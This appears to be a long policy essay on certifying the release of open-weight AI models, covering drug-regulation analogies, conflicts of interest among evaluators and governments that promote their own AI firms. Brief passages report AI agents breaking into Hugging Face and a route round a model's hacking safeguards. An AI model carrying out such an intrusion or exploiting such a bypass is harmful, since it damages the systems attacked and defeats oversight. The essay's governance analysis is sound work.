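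How much certainty the public should want that a drug works depends on the disease. Regulators conventionally accept a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will pass a trial. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* cites an analysis of pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly. In that analysis, the chance that best balanced the harm of a useless drug against the harm of missing a good one was between 23.9% and 27.8%.

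User fees were meant partly to speed up reviews, and reviews did get much faster. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the average review took more than 29 months in 1992, while the median today is 12 months for standard applications and eight for priority ones. The Chamber credits the fees for this. It is a business lobby that wants them renewed, but few would dispute that extra reviewers speed up reviews. Carpenter and colleagues also accept that deadlines may do more good than harm overall, even if they make some decisions worse.

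The argument for taking more risk is weaker for releasing open weights than for approving pancreatic cancer drugs. A dying patient who tries an unproven drug bears most of the risk and would get most of the benefit. When a developer publishes a model's weights, much of the risk falls on hospitals, companies and people who never agreed to it. But as with drugs, delay has hidden victims, such as the software maintainer who would have used the model to find a flaw before an attacker did.

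### From drugs to model weights

Access to raw data would be among the easiest of the FDA's methods to copy. The equivalent of patient-level data is a complete record of each test, including the instructions, the model's answers, the scoring and the exact version of the model. A certifier's staff could use this record to redo the developer's analysis. For example, a developer might count a model's refusal to write an attack as a failed attempt. That would be misleading for an open-weight model, because users can train the refusals away. The certifier could then rescore the test.

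Preregistration would be harder to enforce for AI than for drugs. A drug company can't easily hide a large trial, because it has to notify the FDA, recruit clinics and find hundreds of patients. An AI developer can run a test over a weekend on its own computers and delete the result. The certifier would need automatic logs that the developer couldn't edit, or would have to run the decisive tests itself.

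In-house analysis needs a large staff. Fees and public money paid for the equivalent of 5,153 full-time jobs in drug review in 2025, whereas METR's embedded team at Anthropic has six researchers. A certifier would review far fewer products than the FDA, but six people couldn't both rerun a developer's tests and investigate the world's defences.

The FDA's best evidence comes from trials that compare patients who took a drug with similar patients who didn't. Regulators can't test society's readiness for a model this way, because anyone can get the weights once they are published, so no group of hospitals or attackers can serve as a control.

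Even with trials like these, the FDA often learns about serious dangers after approval. In Carpenter's corrected figures, about 24 of 314 drugs (8%) later needed a black box warning or a withdrawal. The FDA could act on what it learned, and accelerated approval depends on that ability. A readiness certifier would need that kind of evidence before the weights are published. The most practical way to get it is probably for the developer to offer the model from its own servers for several months first, as Z.ai did for a shorter time with GLM-5.3. The certifier could then watch how people used the model and whether defenders kept up, although the most careful attackers would probably wait for the weights.

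## Staff who move between developers and evaluators

Critics of the FDA worry mainly about reviewers who leave for drug companies. AI evaluators also come from the companies they evaluate, sometimes with shares in those companies and friends still there. A readiness certifier would have to deal with four ties: a past job, the hope of a future one, shares, and family or friendship. The cases below show that these ties exist, but not that anyone slanted a finding.

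### Past employers

A former employee knows how a developer's systems work and where its tests are weak, but may also have absorbed the company's assumptions. Someone who spent years at a closed developer might assume that publishing weights is reckless, while someone from an open-weight developer might assume that it's fine.

Evaluators hire from developers. The Axios article *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that an Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR. Tom Cunningham moved to METR from OpenAI. METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, credits him with work on evaluations and infrastructure. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that the report's conflict-of-interest checklist doesn't show his earlier job. The checklist comes from AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations, and covers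 only whether staff work for the developer at the time of the evaluation, so METR seems to have answered it correctly.

Government institutes hire from the same companies and lose staff to them. The UK's AISI hired Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to lead its research, and Jade Leung, formerly of OpenAI, as chief technology officer. Paul Christiano led alignment work at OpenAI, founded the organisation that METR grew out of, and became head of AI safety at the US institute in 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, left in 2025 and joined Anthropic.

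A certifier could keep new staff off reviews of a former employer's models for a year or two, and disclose the old job for longer. Bak-Coleman notes that the journal PNAS counts competing interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper. A similar period would probably cover another of his examples, a researcher who consulted for OpenAI on AI persuasion and later co-wrote a report by the evaluator Transluce that assessed OpenAI's GPT-4o.

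Former employees may also have agreed not to disparage the company. Barnes, METR's founder, signed an agreement with a non-disparagement clause when she left OpenAI. She assumed at the time that OpenAI couldn't sue her for saying something true and reasonable, and later legal advice suggested that the agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. OpenAI dropped such clauses in 2024 after they became public. A certifier should still ask to see evaluators' exit agreements, because an evaluator who fears a lawsuit has a reason to soften criticism.

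### Future employers

An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer has a reason not to annoy it. According to Bot Mutiny, METR disclosed in its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic that someone on the assessment team had discussed a job with the company and turned down the offer that followed. A colleague with no such tie reviewed that person's work.

Bak-Coleman presents this as an evaluator pursuing a job at a company while assessing it. He doesn't mention that the evaluator turned the job down or that a colleague checked the work. The assessment also put Anthropic's acceleration higher than the company's public statements suggested, so it is hard to see the assessment as a favour.

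Still, a second reader is a weaker safeguard than recusal, or taking the person off the work. A colleague can check a calculation but may not notice that a question was left out. Recusal would have been difficult for METR, because losing one full-time member would have removed about 40% of the small team's staff time.

A criminal statute bars US federal employees from taking part in matters that affect the finances of a company with which they are negotiating a job. A private certifier could impose the same rule on its staff by contract. It could also extend the rule to matters affecting the company's competitors, because an evaluator in talks with a developer of closed models has a reason to be hard on a rival whose model is free. But the rule only applies once talks begin, and an ambitious evaluator may have been thinking about the next job for years.

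### Shares

Suppose an evaluator still holds $2 million of shares in a closed developer. If the release of a free rival model would cut their value by 1%, the evaluator would lose $20,000 by approving it. Shares in the developer under review would instead give the evaluator a financial reason to approve. A rule on shareholdings for readiness certifiers therefore has to cover competitors' shares too.

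Restrictions on evaluators' financial interests in developers don't have to cover every holding. If an evaluator has a $200,000 retirement fund with 2% of its money in a developer, a 1% change in the developer's value changes the fund's value by $40. US federal ethics rules exempt diversified funds and small shareholdings for similar reasons.

Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they are evaluating. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) excludes anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from its evaluation. As worded, this norm would still let someone with Anthropic shares evaluate an open-weight rival. Barnes went further than recusal and sold all her OpenAI shares to minimise real or perceived conflicts with METR's work.

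Former employees of a private developer often cannot sell their shares until it arranges or permits a sale, so the developer partly controls when they can become independent of it. Giving the shares away may do little to remove the conflict of interest. Bak-Coleman describes a hypothetical founder who gives his shares to his sister, leaves the company and sets up an organisation to evaluate it. A rule that covered only spouses and dependants would not apply to the sister's shares.

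### Family and friends

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and METR investigated. Curi reported in September that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

If so, the investigator had no spouse on the board during the work. The reply doesn't cover when Christiano and OpenAI began to discuss the seat. That is no reason to suspect an overlap, but a rule for spouses should account for talks as well as start dates. METR's published findings, including that about 700 agents joined the attack, were unflattering to OpenAI. The tie matters more for any new METR work on OpenAI, and METR could address it by keeping that investigator off such work.

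A partner's job, job negotiations and shares are fairly easy to define, so a certifier could treat them as the evaluator's own, but friendship is harder to define. METR discloses that its staff have social ties to AI companies and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges quotes this disclosure and argues that under accountants' independence rules METR would probably have to withdraw from all work on Anthropic. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the audited company would generally count as conflicted.

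An accounting firm would normally replace the conflicted accountant and keep the client. METR has only about 25 technical staff, so it has less room to do that. A certifier could at least have its own office, which would cost little compared with staff pay. It can't forbid friendships with developers' staff, and in such a small field it would struggle to find specialists without them. Kwak's account of bank regulators suggests that people who share a social circle will find the same arguments persuasive, so the certifier could ask someone from outside the field to argue against each draft verdict.

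### Do people go easy on a future employer?

Overseers who hope to be hired by the companies they oversee may go easy on them, or they may work harder and be tougher to show the skills that an employer would pay for. Studies of other professions have found both effects.

*Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) studied credit analysts who left rating agencies to work for companies they had rated. It compared the analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. Before changing jobs, the analysts inflated their future employers' ratings but not those of other companies. The average inflation was only a fraction of a notch (a notch is one step on the rating scale, such as from A to A+). The inflated ratings also became less informative about the employers' credit, so the analysts weren't just using better information.

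*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that examiners at the US patent office granted roughly 10–20% more patents to firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them. The extra patents were of lower quality, judging by how often later patents cited them. A rule that applies only once someone receives a job offer would miss most of this leniency.

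If staff who hope to work for developers approved 15% more borderline models than they otherwise would, the certifier's record would not reveal it. Suppose the certifier rules on five borderline models a year and would approve three of them without this bias. The bias would add about one approval every two years, which nobody could distinguish from chance.

On the whole, the results of *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) fitted the theory that SEC lawyers who want a job in private practice enforce the law more aggressively. There were signs of leniency in some groups of cases. The study followed 336 lawyers through 284 civil cases over misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. It measured aggressiveness by things like the damages collected and whether the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant.

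Perhaps the difference is what a future employer can see. An SEC lawyer argues in public, and the law firm that later hires them didn't pay the penalty. Outsiders can easily see whether a patent was granted, but can see almost nothing of how carefully it was examined. The credit analysts' future employers benefited directly from the generous ratings.

The hope of a job with a developer could make the people who test AI models more thorough and the people who decide on release more lenient. Developers want researchers who can find dangerous behaviour that others missed, so a striking result helps a tester get hired, whereas a refusal to certify mostly just delays the developer. If that is right, the strictest employment rules should apply to those who decide. They may also have moved to the developer before any harm appears, so the blame would fall on a certifier they no longer work for.

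### When most of the experts come from developers

Curi reports that AI companies and safety officials answer these worries by saying that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that employees of leading laboratories are well suited to evaluating models. This is a serious objection to strict rules, because a certifier whose staff have no ties to developers but can't tell a weak test from a strong one would be worse than one with some conflicts of interest.

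How much expertise a certifier loses to a cooling-off rule depends on how broadly the rule applies. A hypothetical certifier has 25 technical staff, 10 of whom came in equal numbers from four developers. Those ten each stay for four years, and their arrivals are spread evenly. A two-year cooling-off period would restrict about five of them at any time.

| What recent arrivals can't review | Staff unavailable for a typical review |
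|---|---|
| Models from their former employer | 1.25 of 25 (5%) |
| Models from any of the four developers | 5 of 25 (20%) |

The narrow rule excludes so few experts that scarcity is a poor reason not to adopt it. The broad rule excludes more, but it also covers a former employee of a closed developer who judges an open-weight rival. Cardiologists have a useful compromise. When the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology write treatment guidelines, they count a tie to a company with a competing product as relevant. Bak-Coleman notes that a panel member with such a tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects. A certifier could let recent arrivals explain how models work but exclude them from the decision, although their explanations could still be slanted.

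Cooling-off periods for people who leave, which *Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends, are harder to impose. California, where METR and several leading developers are based, voids most contracts that stop people from taking another job, so a certifier there would probably need a law to enforce a cooling-off period. Lawmakers could instead put the burden on the developer. Sarbanes-Oxley does this by barring a firm from auditing a company that has hired a member of the audit team as a senior finance executive. With only a few certifiers, though, a developer could use such a rule to get rid of a strict one by hiring one of its staff. It would be safer to make the developer pay for another team to redo the review.

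The Dodd-Frank Act requires a rating agency to review an analyst's recent work on a company if the analyst goes to work there, and to revise the rating if the conflict influenced it. If a developer has already published a model's weights, a review after an evaluator's departure would come too late to undo the release, so the second team would have to finish its review before then.

A certifier loses little expertise when its staff sell their shares, because they keep their knowledge. But the staff give up any future gains and may face a large tax bill. US tax law lets federal officials who have to sell shares for ethics reasons postpone tax on the gain if they reinvest the proceeds in approved assets. A similar rule for certifiers' staff would remove one excuse for keeping shares.

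Higher pay would help with recruitment, but it can't remove the temptation to leave for a developer. In Bak-Coleman's invented case, the developer offers the evaluator four times his salary plus shares. If an evaluator earning $250,000 received such an offer, a 50% pay rise would close only a sixth of the salary gap. The same rise for 25 people would cost about $3.1 million a year. That may be worth paying to keep experienced staff, but the certifier would still need rules on staff discussing jobs with developers.

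The scarcity argument is also much weaker for the half of a readiness judgement that concerns society rather than the model. Developers' former employees know about models, but not necessarily about how quickly hospitals install updates, how DNA suppliers check orders or how incident response teams cope with many attacks at once. Most people who do know these things work elsewhere, so a certifier could hire them without drawing on AI developers. They would have different conflicts of interest. A hospital security chief, for example, might want every release delayed. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests subcontractors and consortia for audits that need wider expertise than one organisation has, and a certifier could use them too.

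### Whether a shared belief is a conflict of interest

Some critics object to evaluators' beliefs as well as their careers. Curi reports that critics have singled out some evaluators, including individuals at METR, for close ties to effective altruism, a philosophical and charitable movement whose followers try to work out how to do the most good. Many of them consider an AI catastrophe one of the world's most serious risks. Bak-Coleman argues that all but a few of the organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum belong to a network that grew with the movement's funding.

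His example of a typical career is Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight. Hedley previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, was a research fellow at Georgetown University, directed the AI programme at the charity Longview Philanthropy and co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute. A career like this shows that someone knows many people in the field, but it doesn't show what they believe or that they would be unfair to any developer.

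A belief about AI risk isn't a secondary interest in Thompson's sense, because forming a view of how much damage a model could do is part of a certifier's job of judging readiness. A doctor who thinks a drug is dangerous doesn't have a conflict of interest for that reason alone. If beliefs counted as conflicts, everyone with an informed opinion would have one, including people who think open weights are safe.

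Belonging to a movement can create secondary interests. A member's friends, next job and grants may all depend on people who share the movement's beliefs. Reputation can be at stake too. An evaluator who has warned for ten years that open weights will end in disaster would be embarrassed if a release went well, as would a campaigner for open models if one went badly. A certifier can ask staff about jobs, grants and public campaigning without asking what they believe.

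The critics disagree about the direction of the bias. People who dislike effective altruism tend to think it makes evaluators alarmist, whereas Gyges and Bak-Coleman mostly worry that evaluators are too close to the companies. For a closed model, alarmism would favor refusal and closeness to the companies would favor approval. But if an open-weight developer asks for approval, an evaluator who fears catastrophe and has friends at Anthropic could have two reasons to find the case for refusal convincing.

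Even if nobody has a conflict of interest, shared beliefs can make additional evaluators less useful. Suppose three evaluators each reach the wrong verdict 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong about 10% of the time. If they all make the same errors because they start from the same assumptions, the majority will be wrong 20% of the time, and the second and third opinions add nothing. Disclosure and recusal can't fix this, since there may be no conflict to disclose.

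Excluding anyone sympathetic to effective altruism would be a mistake, because the certifier would lose many of the people who have studied these risks longest and would have to question applicants about their philosophy. It would do better to recruit people who disagree, including some who expect open weights to do little harm, and record how accurate their predictions are. Before each verdict, every member could write down predictions that can be checked within months, such as how many hospitals will have installed a certain update by March. Twenty predictions for each of five verdicts a year would give a hundred per member, far more evidence than the verdicts themselves. Many would be about defences, so they could be checked even if the certifier refused the release. After a year or two, the certifier could see whether the members who worry most about AI, or those who worry least, had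 been consistently wrong.

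## Governments with a stake in their own AI companies

A certifier whose staff have no ties to any developer could still answer to a government that wants one developer to win. The conflict is greatest in an agency that must both promote an industry and judge it. Most secondary interests are private, so an official can declare them, sell them or step aside. In such an agency, however, the secondary interest is a legal duty to promote the industry, and it applies to everyone who works there.

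Such a body may also treat companies unequally, even if none of them lobbies it. In the earlier model of a certifier's incentives, an agency that gains 1 by approving a domestic model does so at 80% confidence if investigators would trace half of all failures to the agency. If it loses 0.5 by approving a foreign rival's model, perhaps because a minister will be angry, the threshold rises to 110%, which no evidence can meet.

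### Three agencies that promoted what they regulated

From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission had to promote civilian nuclear power while also licensing reactors and keeping them safe. In the mid-1960s its own experts estimated that the worst reactor accident could kill about 45,000 people, and the commission kept the estimate from the public until 1973. In 1974 Congress split the agency, giving licensing and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and research and promotion to a body that later became part of the Department of Energy.

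The split didn't change attitudes at once. The presidential commission on the 1979 Three Mile Island accident found that some of the old promotional outlook survived at the NRC, which had inherited many of its staff from its predecessor. Later critics complained that the NRC was too cautious, and in 2024 Congress told it to rewrite its mission so that it would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power.

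From 1958, the Federal Aviation Administration had a duty to promote aviation. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board, and that year Congress narrowed the duty and made safety the agency's highest priority. But lawmakers said they were addressing a public perception and did not intend to change the agency's organisation or work. Two decades later, the agency still relied on Boeing's employees to help certify the 737 MAX.

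The Minerals Management Service leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them and regulated the safety of their drilling. In 2008 the Interior Department's inspector general found that staff in one of its royalty offices had accepted gifts from oil companies and had sexual relationships with company employees. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and started an 87-day oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The interior secretary then split the service into separate offices for leasing, safety and revenue. All three still answer to the secretary, who also decides how much seabed to lease.

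These reforms came after a disaster or a long public fight, which would be too late for a readiness certifier. They suggest that a new mission statement achieves less than a new organisation, and that even a new organisation's independence depends on who can dismiss its leaders. NRC commissioners have fixed terms, but President Trump dismissed one in June 2025.

### From the AI Action Plan to an unpublished framework

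The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, described open models as having geostrategic value because they could become global standards, and called on the government to create a supportive environment for them. It left developers to decide whether to publish weights. It also gave the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, the job of evaluating frontier models for national security risks.

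The centre was already part of a department whose main purpose is to help American business. When the department renamed the centre in June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" while keeping systems secure (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*), which makes it responsible for both judging and promoting that innovation. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the centre has since renegotiated its testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan.

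By spring 2026, models like Claude Mythos Preview had made the White House more worried about hacking. It drafted an order on testing new models before release and invited technology executives to the signing. According to Lawfare, the White House called off the ceremony hours beforehand, reportedly after phone calls from David Sacks, its former AI czar, and other technology leaders. Trump said he didn't want to threaten America's lead over China (Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026)).

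Trump signed a shorter version of the draft order on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) invites developers to give the government access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, down from 90 days in the draft. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using a classified test of hacking ability, and the Commerce Department has only a consulting role. The order names "global AI dominance" as an aim and rules out any mandatory licence for publishing a model.

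Moving the decision to the NSA weakens the commercial conflict of interest, since the NSA doesn't promote American software. But the NSA breaks into foreign computers as part of its work, so it has its own reasons to want early access to models that are good at hacking.

Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Lawfare describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter did not specify the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had found a way round Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

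Anthropic had an interest in calling the problem minor, and the government may have known more than it told the company. Outsiders can't judge how serious the problem was, because the government published no evidence. A Commerce official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026). The concerns reportedly came from Amazon's chief executive (Just Security, *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*). Amazon took them to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who doesn't directly oversee AI testing (Axios, *Inside the White House's AI power center*, 2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and also develops its own models, so its motives are unclear.

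Late in June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos, and it lifted the remaining controls at the end of the month. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic promised to let the government test future models before release. Bove notes that the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, a sale that open hostility with the administration could have disrupted.

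At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on 26 June, and it launched the model broadly only after the administration agreed in July. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that release now depends on official permission in practice. The think tank firmly opposes Trump, but R Street, which favours free markets, likewise described the Anthropic directive as the mandatory clearance that the June order had disclaimed. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but objects that under secret rules a president could block one company's model and approve that of a rival in which his family had invested. It presents this example as a hypothetical.

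The administration finished its testing framework by the start of August but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. The framework itself is not classified. In November the administration was still refusing to release information about it, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026). Some critics think the secrecy favours large firms.

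The most important detail for open-weight models is that the White House's AI vetting plan would reportedly not apply to them at all. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) attributes this to three people familiar with the policy. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) says the public still doesn't know which models the framework covers, so the report of an exemption rests on anonymous accounts.

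There are respectable reasons for exempting open models. They trail the best closed ones, and a voluntary American scheme couldn't make Chinese developers take part. President Biden's 2025 rule on exporting model weights also exempted published ones, as Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains. A compulsory scheme might not survive in court. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open weights.

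But the AI Security Institute estimated that open models lagged closed ones in hacking ability by only four to seven months. If an exemption depends on the type of release, the government won't examine an open model that reaches the level at which it wanted to examine a closed one, even though it could still restrict the closed model after release but not the open one. Basing the exemption on capability would avoid this.

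### Who the testing centre answers to

CAISI is the closest thing the US has to a government body that could judge readiness, and it has become less independent during 2026. In April the administration replaced CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, days after appointing them. This may have been a sensible precaution against a conflict of interest or a result of the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. The next director left after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute has been filling in.

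In June the administration reportedly told the centre to pause its public reports on models while officials carried out the new order (Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*), but in July the centre published its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The AI Action Plan had asked the centre to evaluate Chinese models and publish the results, including how far the models repeat Communist Party talking points. A government tester that publishes the weaknesses of foreign models but not those of domestic ones will mislead readers, even if every report is accurate.

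Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes an October plan to have three senior CAISSI officials report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official told The Information that the centre had trouble coordinating with the Commerce Department and needed to be closer to decisions on AI. That month Trump also named an AI czar to coordinate efforts to keep the US ahead.

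*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News in November, cited two anonymous former officials who said CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought the centre might gain prominence and money. It could use the money, since its annual budget of $10 million is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

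The White House didn't answer the reporter's specific questions about CAISSI. It said in a statement that Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force" (he prefers to call AI "super intelligence") and had asked his council of science advisers for a report on the risks. It also promised continued American leadership.

Nobody has shown that the White House changed a CAISI finding, but an informal reporting line makes such a change hard to detect because instructions need not be written down. A tester who knows that the White House wants good news about an American model may also write a more favorable summary without being asked. A readiness certifier could reduce this risk by publishing its technical finding before any minister or adviser saw it, so that the government could overrule it only in public.

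### When a government turns on its own company

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that governments don't always favour domestic companies. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to loosen contract terms that barred using its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. R Street notes that no US company had received this label before.

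Anthropic sued, and two courts applying different laws reached different results. In August a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's parallel designation, two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

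As the government argues, a military that depends on a model has reason to worry if the company that made it can change it or object to how it is used. But this concern has nothing to do with whether the model would help criminals. If the officials who raised it also certified readiness, a company that had angered them over a contract couldn't tell whether a refusal to certify was based on the evidence.

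The export controls raised this doubt. Just Security found it unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic, and noted speculation about a link with the Pentagon dispute. No evidence has established a link. Even so, a company that suspects retaliation has less reason to hand over unflattering evidence. A certification law could limit refusals to listed grounds, require written reasons and let the developer appeal. Anthropic asks for much the same in its statement, which supports a government power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute.

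### China, France and Britain

China's government has backed open-weight development more directly. Its 2025 "AI Plus" plan called for a thriving open-source ecosystem, and investment funds linked to several city governments have invested in Z.ai. Chinese developers also need official approval before offering a chatbot to the public, which involves a review that covers political content. So the Chinese state invests in developers, wants their models to spread abroad, and censors those models. A Chinese readiness certifier might examine a model very strictly for political content instead of for whether society is ready for its release.

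During the 2023 negotiations over the EU's AI Act, Mistral, a French start-up that had just begun publishing open weights, argued against strict rules for general-purpose models. One of its co-founding advisers, Cédric O, had been France's minister for digital affairs until 2022. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of such models should follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. President Macron argued that Europe shouldn't regulate technologies it would then fail to produce.

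The final law included binding duties, with lighter ones for open models unless they pose a "systemic risk". In February 2024, soon after governments had agreed the text, Mistral released its strongest model without its weights and announced a partnership with Microsoft. Some members of the European Parliament felt misled, because they had heard so much about protecting a European open-source company. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, there is evidence of the industry's intent and action, and of a shift in France's position, but no proof that the lighter duties harmed the public. Reasonable people also wanted those lighter duties to help research and competition. The case does show that a government can quickly come to see a young company's interests as the nation's.

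Britain has less of a national champion to protect, although Google DeepMind is based in London. Britain's AI Security Institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also tries to attract AI investment. In February 2025 the British government signed a memorandum with Anthropic on using AI in public services. An agreement with OpenAI that July covered possible investment in data centres and closer information sharing with the institute. None of this shows that the institute has softened a result, but the companies whose models it tests can decline to cooperate, and its parent department also wants their investment and help with public services. A separate agency with a legal right to test models would be less exposed to these pressures.

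### The race argument for early release

Governments that promote AI usually defend moving quickly by pointing to a rival. Hedlin argues carefully for American leadership in open-weight models, and wants those models to be tested and safer. Others use similar reasoning to oppose any delay. This reasoning needs several premises to justify releasing a model before society is ready.

Capable Chinese models are already available, which weakens the case for holding back an American model of the same strength. Their availability has little bearing on the case for holding back a stronger model, which would give attackers something they couldn't already download.

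The next claim is that users will adopt Chinese models if American ones are late. Hedlin thinks closed American models can't fully replace open ones because of what draws companies to open models. However, a company can usually switch from one open model to another without anyone's permission. Switching would be harder for companies that have built products around a model, but American developers wouldn't necessarily lose them for good by releasing a few months late.

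American models must also be safer than the ones they displace. Hedlin expects them to be, because the US leads in safety research and has an estimated 75% of the world's computing capacity. He hopes these advantages will produce safeguards that users can't remove. Nobody has reliable safeguards of this kind yet. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing it. A model's country of origin is therefore a poor guide to its safety, and a certifier would have to test each model.

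The argument also depends on publication putting America ahead. Publication may well spread American standards and influence, but Chinese developers can also download American weights, study them and build on them, so publishing early gives away part of whatever technical lead the developer had.

Lastly, the harm from waiting has to exceed the expected harm from release. In the earlier example, where a safe release does 1 unit of good and an unsafe one does 9 units of harm, delay would have to do 4 units of harm to justify release at 50% confidence. Delay could do that much harm in a real emergency. But those who invoke the race rarely estimate the harm, and the ministry most likely to provide an estimate would be the one that promotes the industry.

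A government might set the acceptable level of risk itself, in public and before it knew which company was applying. The certifier would only estimate whether a release met that level. Politicians could still decide to accept more risk for the sake of competition, but they couldn't present that decision as a technical finding.

Hedlin's own remedies would need the same separation between promoting models and judging them. He wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models meet standards of performance and safety. To limit conflicts of interest, it would pay only on delivery and take no shares in the companies. This might produce better models, but the officials running the programme would want to show success, so they shouldn't decide whether a model has met the safety standard. He also suggests building on a Department of Energy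 initiative that promotes open models. The department could promote them while a different body judged them, much as Congress separated the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation in 1974.

### Whether certifying jointly would help

When one government hurries, the other has more reason to hurry too. Suppose an early release by either the US or China harms both countries by 2, and early releases by both harm each country by 3. A country that releases alone also takes 3 in market position from the other. The numbers are illustrative, and each cell gives the American result first.

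| | China waits | China releases early |
|---|---|---|
| US waits | 0, 0 | −5, 1 |
| US releases early | 1, −5 | −3, −3 |

The US and China each do better by releasing early, whatever the other does, so they end up with −3 each when they could both have had 0 by waiting. An agreement to wait would help both, if each could check that the other was keeping to it. If the gain in market position were 1 instead of 3, a country that released first would get −1, and neither would have a reason to do so. The size of the commercial prize, which governments have an incentive to exaggerate, therefore matters as much as the danger.

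Hedlin thinks such an agreement will be easier if both countries publish frontier open-weight models, since they would then be making comparable commitments. If the US had no such models, an American proposal for common standards could look like an attempt to hold back China's industry. This is persuasive, but two governments with similar companies could also agree to approve each other's models without much scrutiny.

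An international panel would dilute any one country's influence. If a panel had members from five countries, and each independently reached the wrong verdict 20% of the time, a majority would wrongly approve an unsafe release about 6% of the time. If the developer's own country and a close ally always voted for approval, that rate would rise to 49%, because only one of the other three members would have to make a mistake. If two rival countries always voted against approval instead, the panel would wrongly refuse 49% of the releases for which society is ready.

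Requiring unanimity would almost eliminate wrongful approvals, but honest mistakes alone would then block 67% of acceptable releases. Excluding members from the developer's country and from countries with competing developers would be better. At present, that would exclude the US and China from decisions on nearly every important model. The remaining countries have fewer specialists, though they could hire some and ask the excluded governments for evidence.

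Secrecy would make an international certifier's work harder. The American benchmarks are classified, so the certifier might need its own tests. Conner notes that it is unclear whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Intelligence agencies might also refuse to tell the certifier what they know about attackers.

An international body can also promote the technology it oversees. The International Atomic Energy Agency's statute requires it both to promote the peaceful use of nuclear energy and to check that countries don't divert material to weapons. Its inspections have still been credible, perhaps because the inspectors' work is technical and the member states watch one another. But a new AI body would not need to do both jobs.

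The case for international certification is stronger for open weights than for most products. A drug approved in one country doesn't automatically reach patients in another, but weights published in one country are soon available worldwide. If ten governments certify separately, a developer with offices in several of them can publish from the most lenient one, and the other nine decisions will hardly matter. A joint system could prevent this only if it included every country with a developer capable of such a release, including those whose governments have the most to gain from early approval.

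## Pressure from open-model advocates and from incumbent developers

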